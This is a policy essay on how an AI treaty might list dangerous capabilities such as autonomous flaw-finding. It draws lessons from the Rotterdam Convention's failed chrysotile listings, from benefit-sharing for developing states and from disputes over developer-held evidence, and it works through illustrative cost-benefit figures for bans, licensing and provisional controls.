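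Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, particularly appeal to poorer states because no foreign government can switch off a model once a ministry has downloaded its weights. The ministry still needs computers powerful enough to run it. A treaty might have to restrict the publication of weights for future flaw-finding models. If it did, these states would lose the form of access that depends least on others' goodwill, and would have good reason to demand a reliable replacement before agreeing to the treaty.

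### What developing states want, and proposals for sharing benefits

Governments, companies and researchers discussed the widening technological gap at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated in the United States and China. Developing states are asking for much more than permission to use finished models. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity that China proposed and more than 140 states co-sponsored. It calls for training, knowledge sharing, technology transfer on agreed terms and a business environment that doesn't discriminate between countries. It doesn't address how to control a dangerous capability, so supporting it doesn't commit a state to any position on listing.

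*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways to share the benefits of AI. Countries or companies can share the inputs for building AI, such as computing power and data, widen access to existing AI systems, or pass on some of the money made from AI. Supporters have different aims, including economic development, technological independence and persuading more states to join agreements on AI.

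Each method has a drawback when the capability is dangerous. Computing power gives a country the most independence, but it can also help build the kind of model the treaty is meant to control. Access to a hosted model is easier to supervise, but the host can withdraw it. Money is the safest thing to share, but it helps least with urgent needs, such as a hospital that needs its software repaired this month.

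The money may also come too late. Under the windfall clause, proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits that were extraordinarily large. A company could keep that promise and pay nothing for years, while a control on flaw-finding would affect hospitals immediately.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an older example of exchanging access for control. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and members promise to help one another with peaceful nuclear energy. But shared technology can be misused. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by tightening their rules, and developing states have complained ever since that the promised help is hard to get. An AI treaty that promised access without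 security conditions could also lead to misuse and then to tighter restrictions.

### Do poorer states lose most from a control?

A control may hurt poorer states most, because their hospitals can rarely afford to hire people to find software flaws if they can't use a model to do it. But those hospitals may also have old software and no money to recover from an attack, so they would also be hurt most if criminals got the capability.

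Suppose the number of successful attacks on a poor country's hospitals each year depends on who has a flaw-finding model, as in the invented figures below.

| | Attackers have the model | Attackers don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals have it** | 12 | 4 |
| **Hospitals don't** | 30 | 10 |

If the hospitals could never afford the model, they start with 30 attacks, and a control that keeps it from criminals reduces the number to 10. The country gains from the listing even though its hospitals get no access. If the hospitals had the model and the control takes it from both them and the criminals, attacks fall only from 12 to 10. The worst result comes from a control that hospitals obey and criminals get around, because attacks then rise from 12 to 30. If hospitals get licensed access and the control keeps the model from everyone else, attacks fall to 4.

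To tell whether a control hurts poor countries, we need to know whether their defenders already have the capability and whether the control will restrict attackers. A developer that opposes a listing on behalf of developing countries should be able to show that its product is in use there, at a price local hospitals can pay. If it isn't, those hospitals lose only a benefit they might have had later.

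Exporters sometimes present their own interests as those of poorer customers, as asbestos exporters have been accused of doing. One way to test such a claim is to offer guaranteed access to the model even if the capability is listed. That should satisfy a hospital that needs the model, but it won't satisfy a company that wants an unrestricted market. The test isn't perfect, because a government may have good reason to distrust the guarantee. Some countries have a legal right to morphine and still can't get enough of it.

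Developing states also differ in what they want. China, which counts as a developing country at the UN, proposed listing ketamine because it was worried about abuse, and other governments supported control for the same reason. A state with few hospitals online but many citizens using mobile banking might want a strict control on flaw-finding, while a neighbour with a growing software industry might want a mild one. A committee should therefore ask individual governments for evidence, and not assume that a regional group's spokesperson describes what every member needs.

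### Keeping it off the list, guaranteeing access or paying for help

Governments often argue for an exemption, a refusal to list and financial help in the same speech, though they solve different problems.

| Remedy | Example | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the item off the list | Ketamine | Even the mildest control would cut off an essential use | No common controls and little data |
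| Guarantee access under a listing | DDT | Members can identify the essential users | The right is worth little if nobody supplies the item |
| Pay compensation or give technical help | Funding for alternatives to listed chemicals | The state lacks money, staff or equipment | Donors may pay late or not at all |

If the treaty's mildest control were a duty to report, it would be hard to justify keeping flaw-finding off the list to protect access. The duty would fall on the developer, not on users such as a clinic in Malawi. Opponents of listing ketamine had a stronger case because even the mildest control available included licensing. Drafters can therefore remove much of the access argument against listing by including a level of control that places no duty on users.

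Once members choose licensing, poorer states need guaranteed access, with terms that deal with the ways they are likely to lose it:

- **Refusal.** A government that hosts a licensed developer may not refuse a qualified defender because of nationality alone.
- **Paperwork.** One national or regional cybersecurity team can hold a licence and test systems for many hospitals, so each hospital doesn't have to apply.
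- **Delay.** If the regulator misses its deadline, the applicant gets temporary access to a closely monitored version on the developer's computers.
- **Sudden withdrawal.** The host government gives notice and reasons before it cuts off a foreign user. In an emergency it can act immediately, but the suspension ends after a short period unless independent experts confirm the danger.

Exporting states will probably insist on an exception for national security, and a broad exception would allow another order like the one in June. The United States is unlikely to give up the power to issue such orders altogether. States might still agree to a narrower commitment that a government suspending the full capability will try to keep a safer version available for repairing code. Users could then continue some of their defensive work while officials investigate.

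Access to a model also doesn't repair anything. A hospital with no technicians would receive a list of weaknesses it couldn't fix, and the list would be valuable to a thief. Technical help should therefore pay for staff and repairs as well as subscriptions. Cash compensation is worse, because the finance ministry may receive the money while the hospital remains exposed, and members would have to agree on the size of a forgone benefit that is hard to estimate.

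Article 13 of the Stockholm Convention recognises that how well developing members carry out their duties will depend on whether developed members provide the promised money and technology. That gives poorer states some leverage, but copying the provision directly into an AI treaty would be risky. If donors paid late, a state could delay its controls, and criminals could use a model hosted there to attack hospitals anywhere. Drafters could instead require every member to apply the minimum control from the start and let funding affect only the stricter measures. For example, a poor state would not have to license its own defenders' use until the regional team meant to serve them is working.

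## Preventing benefit claims from blocking a listing

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a mineral fibre that manufacturers mix into cement for roofs and water pipes. It causes cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary, and the World Health Organization wants every country to ban it. Governments have tried for about twenty years to list it under the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals. A few states, including the largest producers, have blocked every attempt, even though the Convention's listing test has no economic criterion.

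### A test that ignores economic value

The Rotterdam Convention has 167 members. Once they list a chemical, each importing country declares whether it will accept shipments, and exporting governments must make their companies comply with that decision. Listing a chemical does not ban making, selling or using it.

The Chemical Review Committee, a group of experts nominated by governments, can recommend listing a chemical after governments in two regions have banned or severely restricted it. Under Annex II of the treaty (FCDO, 2004), the committee checks that each government acted to protect health or the environment and relied on a scientific evaluation of the risk under local conditions. It also considers whether the measure reduced the risk, whether the reasons for it apply elsewhere, and whether countries still trade the chemical.

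A government that reports a ban may attach an assessment of the ban's socio-economic effects, but none of the Annex II criteria concerns those effects, so Annex II sets a hazard-only test in the terms used here.

Drafters of an AI treaty should not copy the criterion in Annex II of the Rotterdam Convention that intentional misuse is not in itself an adequate reason to list a chemical. Most of the danger from autonomous flaw-finding comes from misuse by criminals, so a developer could use the same clause to keep that capability off a list.

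### Chrysotile since 2006

In a single decision in October 2006, the conference of the parties agreed that chrysotile met the legal requirements for listing, including the Annex II criteria, but left it off the list because members had not reached consensus. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 October 2006* (2006) records that Canada opposed the listing and called the conference a body for policy decisions. Canada had a point, since the treaty leaves the final decision to governments. Ukraine and Iran wanted more information on alternatives, which Annex II does not require.

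The other forms of asbestos were already on the list, but they had little commercial value left. Chrysotile was still worth about $600 million a year in trade, according to an estimate cited in *Chrysotile on Ice* (Renner, 2007). Renner reports that the objectors cited either scientific uncertainty or the material's usefulness.

Some states that had opposed the listing later changed their position. Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, when its asbestos mining industry was dying (Medical Xpress, 2012). By 2023, Ukraine, Iran and Peru also supported the listing, according to *UN Convention Defiled*, an account by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen. Other states continued to oppose it. The table combines Renner's and Kazan-Allen's lists with those in Insurance Journal (2011), Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* and the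 Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025).

| Conference | States that objected |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam, possibly others |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
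| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe |

Belarus had just joined the Convention when it objected in 2025. Winning over Canada did not help the supporters much, because under a consensus rule any one of the remaining objectors could block the listing.

The objectors gave scientific and economic reasons in 2025. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient, and Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. Belarus, India and Kyrgyzstan cited chrysotile's importance to their economies, as did Laos, which the Council does not count among the objectors. An employers' group from Kazakhstan spoke about jobs in the chrysotile cement industry. Russia and Kazakhstan are major exporters and account for up to 70% of world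 production, according to Chemistry World.

Several governments opposed listing one chemical but supported listing another. Allan and colleagues report that Belarus supported listing the weedkiller paraquat two days before it opposed listing chrysotile. Argentina, Ecuador, Paraguay and Uruguay opposed listing paraquat but supported listing chrysotile. We would expect this pattern if economic interests largely decided who objected. It doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest about the science, because a government may know more about a chemical that its own farmers or factories depend on.

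The Council of the European Union considers the arguments about economic importance, and the renewed dispute over the science, inconsistent with the Convention's criteria. Its view didn't change the result, because a government can withhold consent without a valid reason. The criteria limit what the committee can consider, but they can't keep benefits out of the final decision when every state has a veto.

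A failed listing can also do harm. Solidar Suisse, a Swiss aid group, and some trade unions told the 2025 conference that the asbestos lobby uses the failure to list chrysotile as evidence that people can use it safely. An AI developer could similarly cite a blocked listing as evidence that its model is safe, even if most members had voted to call the model dangerous.

### Two pesticides listed late, and one blocked

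The 2025 conference listed two long-disputed pesticides, carbosulfan and fenthion. Members had agreed in 2015 that the fenthion product met the criteria, so its listing took ten years. Latin American and EU delegates complained of a ten-year delay for both pesticides, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 May 2025* (2025) puts the delay for carbosulfan at eight years, counted from the committee's recommendation.

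Fenthion kills quelea birds, which eat crops in Africa. The few states that had blocked its listing were worried about food security. Before the 2025 conference, the treaty's secretariat held a webinar on other ways to control the birds. One observer wondered whether this kind of support had changed minds, while some delegates suspected that nobody was using the product any more.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) notes that countries using the two pesticides had held up those listings, whereas producers are behind nearly all the remaining disputes. A user will usually drop an objection if it gets a good substitute, but a substitute won't satisfy a producer, which would lose sales to it. Technical help is therefore likely to win over a hospital that opposes a control on flaw-finding, but not the developer that sells the model.

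The same governments treated the pesticide chlorpyrifos differently under two treaties within a few days. The Stockholm Convention's members agreed to eliminate it, with exemptions that some had requested late. Under the Rotterdam Convention, they couldn't even agree to exchange information about it when it is traded.

| Conference year | Rotterdam: listed, out of those recommended | Stockholm: listed, out of those recommended |
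|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 2025 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 3 |

The treaty with the stricter controls lists more chemicals, probably in part because it gives a reluctant state ways to protect itself without blocking the listing. The state can ask for an exemption or opt out, and it knows that the other states can outvote it. Under the Rotterdam Convention, blocking is the only option for a state that dislikes a listing. The two treaties also cover different sets of chemicals, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the rules.

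### The failed vote of 2023

In 2023, fourteen members proposed getting around the veto by creating a new Annex VIII for chemicals that the conference couldn't agree to list in Annex III. According to the Council of the European Union (2023), members that accepted the new annex could have added chemicals to it by a qualified majority and applied the consent procedure to them. The others could have kept using Annex III alone.

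Adding an annex meant amending the treaty, which requires a three-quarters majority. Russia twice appealed against holding a vote, and members had to decide each appeal by secret ballot, which took several hours. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* reports that 92 of the 132 members voting supported the proposal, seven fewer than it needed. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have passed with four votes to spare. Kazan-Allen notes that many delegates had left before the vote.

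Even if the vote had succeeded, the amendment would not have taken effect until more than 120 governments ratified it, which would have taken years. Drafters of an AI treaty can't count on fixing a bad voting rule later, because the states that benefit from it will have a say in whether to change it.

### The case for the objectors

The objectors argue that listing does much more than start an exchange of information. Pesticides listed under the Rotterdam Convention are classed as highly hazardous under the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's code of conduct, and the goal of a separate global framework is to end the use of such pesticides in farming by 2035. IISD, the institute that publishes Earth Negotiations Bulletin, notes that listed pesticides could become part of global efforts to ban highly hazardous ones. A government that agreed only to share information may have good reason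 to feel misled.

Private certification may have a similar effect. Supermarkets often want farmers to be certified as meeting certain standards, and Argentina says certifiers treat a listing as a ban, which shuts its farmers out of foreign markets. Observers at the 2025 conference replied that the major certifiers had classed the disputed pesticides as hazardous without waiting for a listing. One observer complained that some governments claim harm to trade "which they can't systematically prove".

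Brazil also criticised the quality of the national bans behind the committee's recommendations, and this criticism has some support. In September 2025, the committee found that many of the 35 notifications before it failed the criteria, often because a country had acted without evaluating the risk under its own conditions. But the committee caught those failures itself, so they are weak grounds for a veto over the notifications it accepted.

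Some members proposed in 2025 that the Rotterdam Convention consider the socio-economic effects of listing, as the Stockholm Convention's committee does. Others replied that the two treaties have different purposes, and one group refused to accept anything that would complicate listing. The Stockholm committee assesses economic effects because members have to choose between bans, restrictions and exemptions. A Rotterdam listing involves no such choice, so its economic effects come from how other organisations use the list. Those effects should be studied, but a review before each listing would give states that can veto it another point to dispute.

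The last argument is that consensus keeps states in the treaty. An addition to Annex III binds every member, and the Convention allows no reservations, so an outvoted state would have to comply or leave. Karissa Kovner, representing the United States as an observer in 2023, opposed the Annex VIII proposal and urged members to do more to secure consensus. Russia and Kazakhstan, the treaty's two biggest asbestos exporters, don't apply the consent procedure to chrysotile now, so if they left over chrysotile, only the controls on other chemicals would be weakened.

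### A harm finding that stays settled

The conference's 2006 decision on chrysotile was in effect a finding that chrysotile is harmful, but it had no legal consequences, so members lost nothing by disputing the science again nineteen years later. Russia and Kyrgyzstan seem to have recognized that the decision threatened their position in 2006, when they complained that it gave the committee's recommendation too much weight.

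The finding would be harder to ignore if it automatically required developers to report. A government could still reopen the argument at the conference, but its developers would have to report in the meantime.

The committee could have made a mistake, so any member should be able to ask it to reconsider the finding in light of new evidence, with the finding remaining in force in the meantime. The committee would also need to decide by majority, or a single member could still block a decision there. The Rotterdam committee can already adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus.

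### Majority votes and opt-outs

The Rotterdam Convention already allows majority votes on its other annexes. Its drafters withheld them only for the list of chemicals.

| List | How members change it | Whom the change binds |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, Annex III | Consensus | Every member |
| Rotterdam, other annexes | Consensus or, as a last resort, a three-quarters vote | Members that don't opt out within a year |
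| Stockholm, lists of chemicals | Consensus or, as a last resort, a three-quarters vote | Members that don't opt out within a year, except those that chose on joining to accept each change separately |

A three-quarters rule would probably have put chrysotile on the list. The EU can cast one vote for each of its 27 member states. If the governments that spoke on chrysotile in 2025 had been the only ones to vote, the result would have been about 60 to 7. On more contested items, opponents could still gather enough votes to block a listing under the same rule, as the 2023 vote showed.

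The opt-out makes majority voting less threatening, because an outvoted state can stay in the treaty without accepting the new listing. It also limits what the vote can achieve. Under the Stockholm rules, Russia and Kazakhstan could have opted out and gone on exporting chrysotile. Importing countries would still have had the committee's guidance and could have refused shipments.

Votes can also fail for practical reasons. In a 2025 dispute over electing officials, Russia demanded a secret ballot and asked the secretariat to check that enough members were present. After a long delay, too few members were present, so the conference couldn't vote. An AI treaty should fix voting days in advance, let governments vote remotely, and limit how many times a member can challenge the procedure.

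### Deadlines and provisional control

A deadline helps only if the treaty specifies what happens when the deadline passes. In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed dropping a chemical from the agenda if three conferences in a row had failed to agree on whether to list it, though members could nominate it again with updated data. Opponents replied that this would reward blocking. Colombia, the EU and others suggested putting the listing to a vote after three failures. Both proposals set the same deadline, but Kazakhstan's would have removed chrysotile from the agenda, while a vote would probably have listed it. Kazakhstan withdrew its proposal.

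Three conferences would take about six years, which is far too long for AI. A treaty could give members 90 days after the harm finding to vote on stricter controls. If they miss the deadline, the minimum level of control would apply.

Without a provisional control, a developer saves money for as long as members argue about the listing. If a control would cost it $10 million a month, a ten-year delay like fenthion's would save it $1.2 billion. If a provisional control applies while members deliberate, the developer loses money during the delay and wants a quick decision. But a rival developer's government may then want to prolong the talks to keep the product off the market. This is another reason for provisional controls to expire quickly, and they should begin only after the committee has screened the evidence.

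In 2006, New Zealand suggested the reverse, that members list chrysotile at once but apply the listing only after they had dealt with each other's concerns. This would have put the harm on record, but unless the decision included a starting date, the objectors could still have kept the listing from taking effect.

### Disclosing interests

An organisation's name may not reveal who pays for it. In 2006, the Chrysotile Institute argued that chrysotile was less toxic than other asbestos and a cost-effective ingredient for water pipes in poorer countries. The institute was a nonprofit, but Renner notes that the Canadian government funded it. In 2025, an alliance of trade unions called "Chrysotile" opposed listing chrysotile, while other unions pleaded for it.

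Anyone who gives evidence to an AI treaty's committee should have to disclose funding, shareholdings and recent employment. The rule should also cover those who argue that a capability is harmful, such as a company that wants regulators to restrict a competitor. Governments could disclose how much of the world's supply of the capability their own companies provide.

Disclosure helps committee members decide which studies to check most carefully, but it has much less effect on the final vote. Everyone at the Rotterdam conferences knew that Russia exported asbestos, yet Russia could still block the listing.

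### Putting the burden of proof on the claimant

Members may never settle some disputes over benefits, so a treaty needs a rule for deciding on a listing while a dispute is unresolved. If supporters must prove that the listing won't harm trade, uncertainty keeps the item off the list. If objectors must prove that it will, the listing goes ahead despite the possible loss.

The second rule makes sense because claimants usually have the best information, as they do with exemptions. Argentina could compare its farmers' certificates, prices and sales before and after earlier listings. The Convention covers more than fifty chemicals, so there should be enough cases to look for a pattern. If certifiers changed their rules only after a listing, Argentina would have a strong case for help or for a change in how certifiers use the list.

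For AI, a claimant should have to specify which control it objects to, which users would lose access, and why they couldn't use a safer tool. The committee would disregard a claim that left these out. But it shouldn't expect a small hospital to produce an economic model. The treaty's secretariat could collect the data for small organizations, while developers with large revenues pay for their own studies.

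Whoever claims a benefit should have to prove it, but the state or expert body that nominates a capability should still have to show that it is dangerous. Otherwise, governments could list a rival's product on suspicion and wait for the developer to prove its worth.

### How accurate are forecasts of regulatory costs?

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, most of them American. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. Campaigners often argue that industry exaggerates the cost of every new rule, and they can cite cases where compliance turned out to be cheap, but systematic comparisons show more mixed results.

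The US environmental and workplace safety agencies often accurately forecast the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. When they were wrong, their forecasts were too low about as often as too high. Their forecasts of total cost were too high largely because the rules reduced less pollution or protected fewer people than expected, so their forecasts of benefits may also have been too high. They consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, partly because companies found cheaper ways to comply.

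Other reviews also give little support to a general rule. In 2005, the White House budget office examined 47 federal rules and found that agencies overestimated benefits more often than costs. Simpson (2014), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, found the evidence too weak to establish a consistent bias. All these samples are small and include only rules that somebody later studied. They also mostly test forecasts by regulators, who have less reason than a developer to exaggerate.

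A committee should therefore ask for the cost per user and the number of users separately, rather than cut every industry forecast by, say, half on the assumption that all of them are inflated. A developer may be right that losing a flaw-finding model would cost a hospital $150,000 a year, but wrong that ten thousand hospitals would lose it. The committee can check both figures at the first review, and ask for stronger evidence from a developer whose last forecast was far off.

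### When the developer holds the evidence

Claims about AI are harder to check than claims about asbestos, because the developer holds much of the evidence. Even an evaluator with inside access may not be free to publish it.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed successive Anthropic reports on the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

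METR got much more access for its next assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR see extensive internal data but had the right to redact anything that was not public, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

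That reason could be sincere and still suit the company's commercial interests. The information would certainly help any competitor, and it might help a careless one build a dangerous model. Readers can't judge how much each concern mattered without seeing the redacted material.

The arrangement did protect readers in some ways. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also publicly disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

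A treaty's members would still have trouble voting on evidence like this. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. A government that sees only the conclusion can't judge whether its own experts would have interpreted the evidence differently.

The assessment concerned danger, but a developer could make claims about benefits in the same way, for instance by citing confidential records of attacks its model had prevented. An AI treaty could set different rules for different degrees of secrecy:

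- If the developer shows the evidence to nobody outside the company, it doesn't count in favour of a benefit.
- If the treaty's evaluators see the evidence but can't publish it, it counts as far as they confirm it, and they describe what they left out.
- If the developer withholds evidence about harm, the committee may assume the worst result that the available tests make plausible.

Members could also nominate a few experts to read the unredacted material in a secure room, so that governments don't have to rely on a single evaluator. Those experts might leak it, and some governments would be tempted to pass trade secrets to their own companies. The treaty should also specify who pays the evaluators and guarantee their access, because a developer that can later refuse an evaluator access has some influence over what the evaluator writes now.

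### If the United States or China opts out

China and the United States, which was not a member, both resisted majority voting under the Rotterdam Convention, even though the duty at issue was only to exchange information. *Rotterdam Convention reform campaign gets close in Geneva* names both, along with Russia, among the leaders of the opposition to the 2023 proposal. It was published by Union Aid Abroad-APHEDA, an Australian trade union aid group that supported the proposal. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let a majority of other states decide what its AI companies may sell.

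The United States and China might accept majority voting if they could opt out of listings, but a listing could then achieve very little. American companies offer the most capable closed models, and Chinese companies publish the best open-weight ones. If the United States opted out of a listing for flaw-finding, its companies could go on selling the full capability over the internet. Other members could forbid their own hospitals and banks to buy it without a licence, but they couldn't easily stop criminals from buying it. If China opted out and a Chinese company published the weights, anyone could download them.

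Such a vote could even do harm, because defenders would obey a control that attackers could get around. Importing countries can stop asbestos at the port, but they have much less control over a model that runs on a computer abroad.

The loss from an opt-out depends on the control. A duty to report would still be useful if the United States or China opted out, because members would learn about the models developed everywhere else. The treaty could also make reporting a condition of membership and let states opt out only of the stricter controls. The two countries might accept mandatory reporting more readily than a licensing rule they hadn't agreed to, though both would worry about revealing what their intelligence agencies can do.

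Members could adopt the stricter controls by majority vote but delay their start until the two states that host the leading developers have accepted them. Each government could accept on condition that the other did, so neither would have to restrict its own companies first. This would give each country a veto over licensing, but unlike Russia's veto over chrysotile, it would leave the harm finding and the duty to report in place.

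Members could also refuse to buy AI services from a country that opts out. The threat would have some force if the EU, Japan and India made it together. But a small country that relies on American models for its own security would hurt itself more than it hurt the United States by boycotting them, so few governments would keep up a boycott for long.

An opt-out is still better than a veto, because it exempts one state and leaves the others free to act. A government that opts out should have to publish its reasons, including any claim about economic benefits. The opt-out should expire at the next review unless the government renews it with current evidence.

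## One capability taken through three listing rules

After a committee has checked the claims about harm and benefit, members still need a rule for deciding what to do. Depending on the rule, the same figures can lead to a ban, a licence or no listing. The example below uses invented figures for autonomous flaw-finding.

Suppose the capability adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that costs the world $4 trillion, an average of $20 billion a year. It also adds $15 billion a year in harm from routine crime, such as ransom attacks on small firms, so the total added harm is $35 billion a year. Developers claim that their models bring $400 billion a year in benefits. The committee subtracts the benefits of other uses and of any prevented attacks that the harm figure already reflects, which leaves $40 billion that depends on flaw-finding.

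Members are considering two controls. A ban would prevent 90% of the added harm and forgo the whole $40 billion. Licensing would prevent 70%, because some criminals would get into approved users' accounts, and it would forgo $8 billion.

| $ billion a year | Harm prevented | Benefit forgone | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 31.5 | 40 | −8.5 |
| Licensing | 24.5 | 8 | +16.5 |
| No listing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

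The ban prevents $7 billion more harm than licensing does, but it forgoes $32 billion more in benefits.

### What each rule leads to

Under a *hazard-only test* with an automatic ban, members list the capability because $35 billion of harm a year exceeds any threshold they are likely to have set. The ban then leaves the world $8.5 billion a year worse off than if they had done nothing.

A *balancing test* compares total benefit with total harm. The claimed benefit of $400 billion far exceeds the $35 billion harm, so the capability stays off the list. Correcting the benefit to $40 billion doesn't change the result. That result is accurate, since the capability does slightly more good than harm, but it is unhelpful because members never consider licensing, which would keep $32 billion of the benefit and remove $24.5 billion of the harm.

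Under a *sequential procedure*, members first list the capability because of the harm, then compare the controls and choose licensing, which produces a gain of $16.5 billion a year.

The hazard-only test does badly here because of the ban attached to it. If the treaty had attached licensing to every listing, members would have gained the same $16.5 billion without collecting any economic evidence. But the drafters would have had to pick licensing years earlier, for capabilities nobody had seen yet, including some that might need a ban.

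### How the invented figures compare with real estimates

GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts total cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $15 billion of routine damage would raise that total by 3%. The interval is too wide for anyone to confirm such an increase from the global total, even after it had happened.

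Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated the added harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They divided cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and, for each, multiplied the extra attempts by the chance of success and the loss per success. For ransomware and similar break-ins at larger firms, they assumed that AI adds 5,000 attempts a year to an existing 50,000. They set the success rate at 60% because the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten test runs. At $4 million per success, the added harm comes to $12 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds depends heavily on who can use the model.

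| Access to the model | Added harm, $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 135.8 |
| Anyone can use it through the developer's service | 67.9 |
| The same, with safety filters | 39.3 |
| Vetted users only | 0.32 |

Vetting removes more than 99% of the harm in this model, compared with 70% for licensing in the invented example. But Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for the effect of each kind of access, and they treat the figure for vetted users as a target for auditors to check. They also left out defensive uses of AI. If defensive AI cancelled half the harm from simpler attacks such as phishing, the $67.9 billion would fall to $43.1 billion.

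Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle how much routine damage AI is causing. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reported in July that a US government catalogue showed no rise in the number of flaws attackers were exploiting, although the number of recorded flaws was on course to double. Google staff had found 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one update to its Chrome browser. But attackers took an average of 24 hours to exploit a flaw, down from 72 the year before. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

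A $4 trillion disaster is within the range that insurers consider. In *Counting the economic cost*, the insurance market Lloyd's modelled a cyberattack on a major payment system and put the average global loss at $3.5 trillion over five years. The modelled losses range from $2.3 trillion, with a likelihood of 1 in 30 years, to $16 trillion, with a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 years.

Those likelihoods are easy to misread. A 1-in-30-year event has about a 3.3% chance of happening each year, but Claims Journal (2023) reports 3.32% as the chance over five years, or about 0.7% a year. For a $4 trillion disaster, the average loss is $133 billion a year on the first reading and $27 billion on the second. Both figures cover all such attacks, with or without AI, so a new capability would add only part of that loss.

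### Changing the figures

The next table varies one assumption at a time. In the last row, attackers can download a similar model from a country outside the treaty, so a ban prevents only 30% of the harm and licensing only 20%.

| Net result, $ billion a year | Ban | Licensing | No listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | −8.5 | **+16.5** | 0 |
| Benefits twice as large | −48.5 | **+8.5** | 0 |
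| 5% yearly chance of disaster | **+153.5** | +142.5 | 0 |
| No chance of disaster | −26.5 | **+2.5** | 0 |
| Attackers get around the controls | −29.5 | −1 | **0** |

Licensing is worthwhile even if the disaster can never happen, because it prevents $10.5 billion of routine damage at a cost of $8 billion. The ban is better than licensing only when the yearly chance of disaster exceeds about 3.6%. A government that puts the chance at 0.1% and one that puts it at 3% can therefore vote for the same control. They need to argue about the probability only if somebody has good evidence that it is above 3.6%.

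How well the controls work is just as important. With the starting figures, licensing has to prevent at least 23% of the harm to cover its cost. If it prevents less, members would do better with a duty to report.

The balancing test performs worst when the danger is greatest. At a 5% chance of disaster, the added harm is $215 billion a year, still less than the $400 billion that developers claim, so the capability stays off the list and the world misses a gain of $153.5 billion a year. The automatic ban is the right choice in this case but a poor one in the others.

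A sequential procedure can lead to the best result in every row, but only if somebody proposes the best option, and members have accurate figures and vote for it. A committee that compared only a ban and a licence would miss safety filters, even where filters were the better choice. In Anterola and colleagues' figures, filters remove about 42% of the harm from public access, and equally effective filters would prevent $14.7 billion of harm in the invented example. With the starting figures, that isn't enough to beat licensing, even if the filters cost nothing. If the benefits are twice as large, though, licensing is worth only $8.5 billion, so filters would beat it if they gave up less than $6.2 billion in benefits.

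### The cost of two years without a control

The sequential procedure is weakest when the danger is high and the evaluation is slow. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 5%, and members spend two years comparing controls while developers sell the capability freely. An immediate ban would be worth $153.5 billion a year, so the delay costs about $307 billion. The fastest recent chemical review under the Stockholm Convention took a little over two years.

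That loss is an average, and members would probably not notice it. There is a 90% chance that two years pass without the disaster, in which case the delay would look like sensible caution.

Starting a provisional control at the harm finding avoids most of the loss. The table compares three ways of handling the two years after that finding. Each figure is the loss compared with having the best control from the first day.

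| During the two-year evaluation | Loss if the yearly chance of disaster is 0.5% | Loss if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No control | $33 billion | $307 billion |
| Provisional licensing | 0 | $22 billion |
| Provisional ban | $50 billion | 0 |

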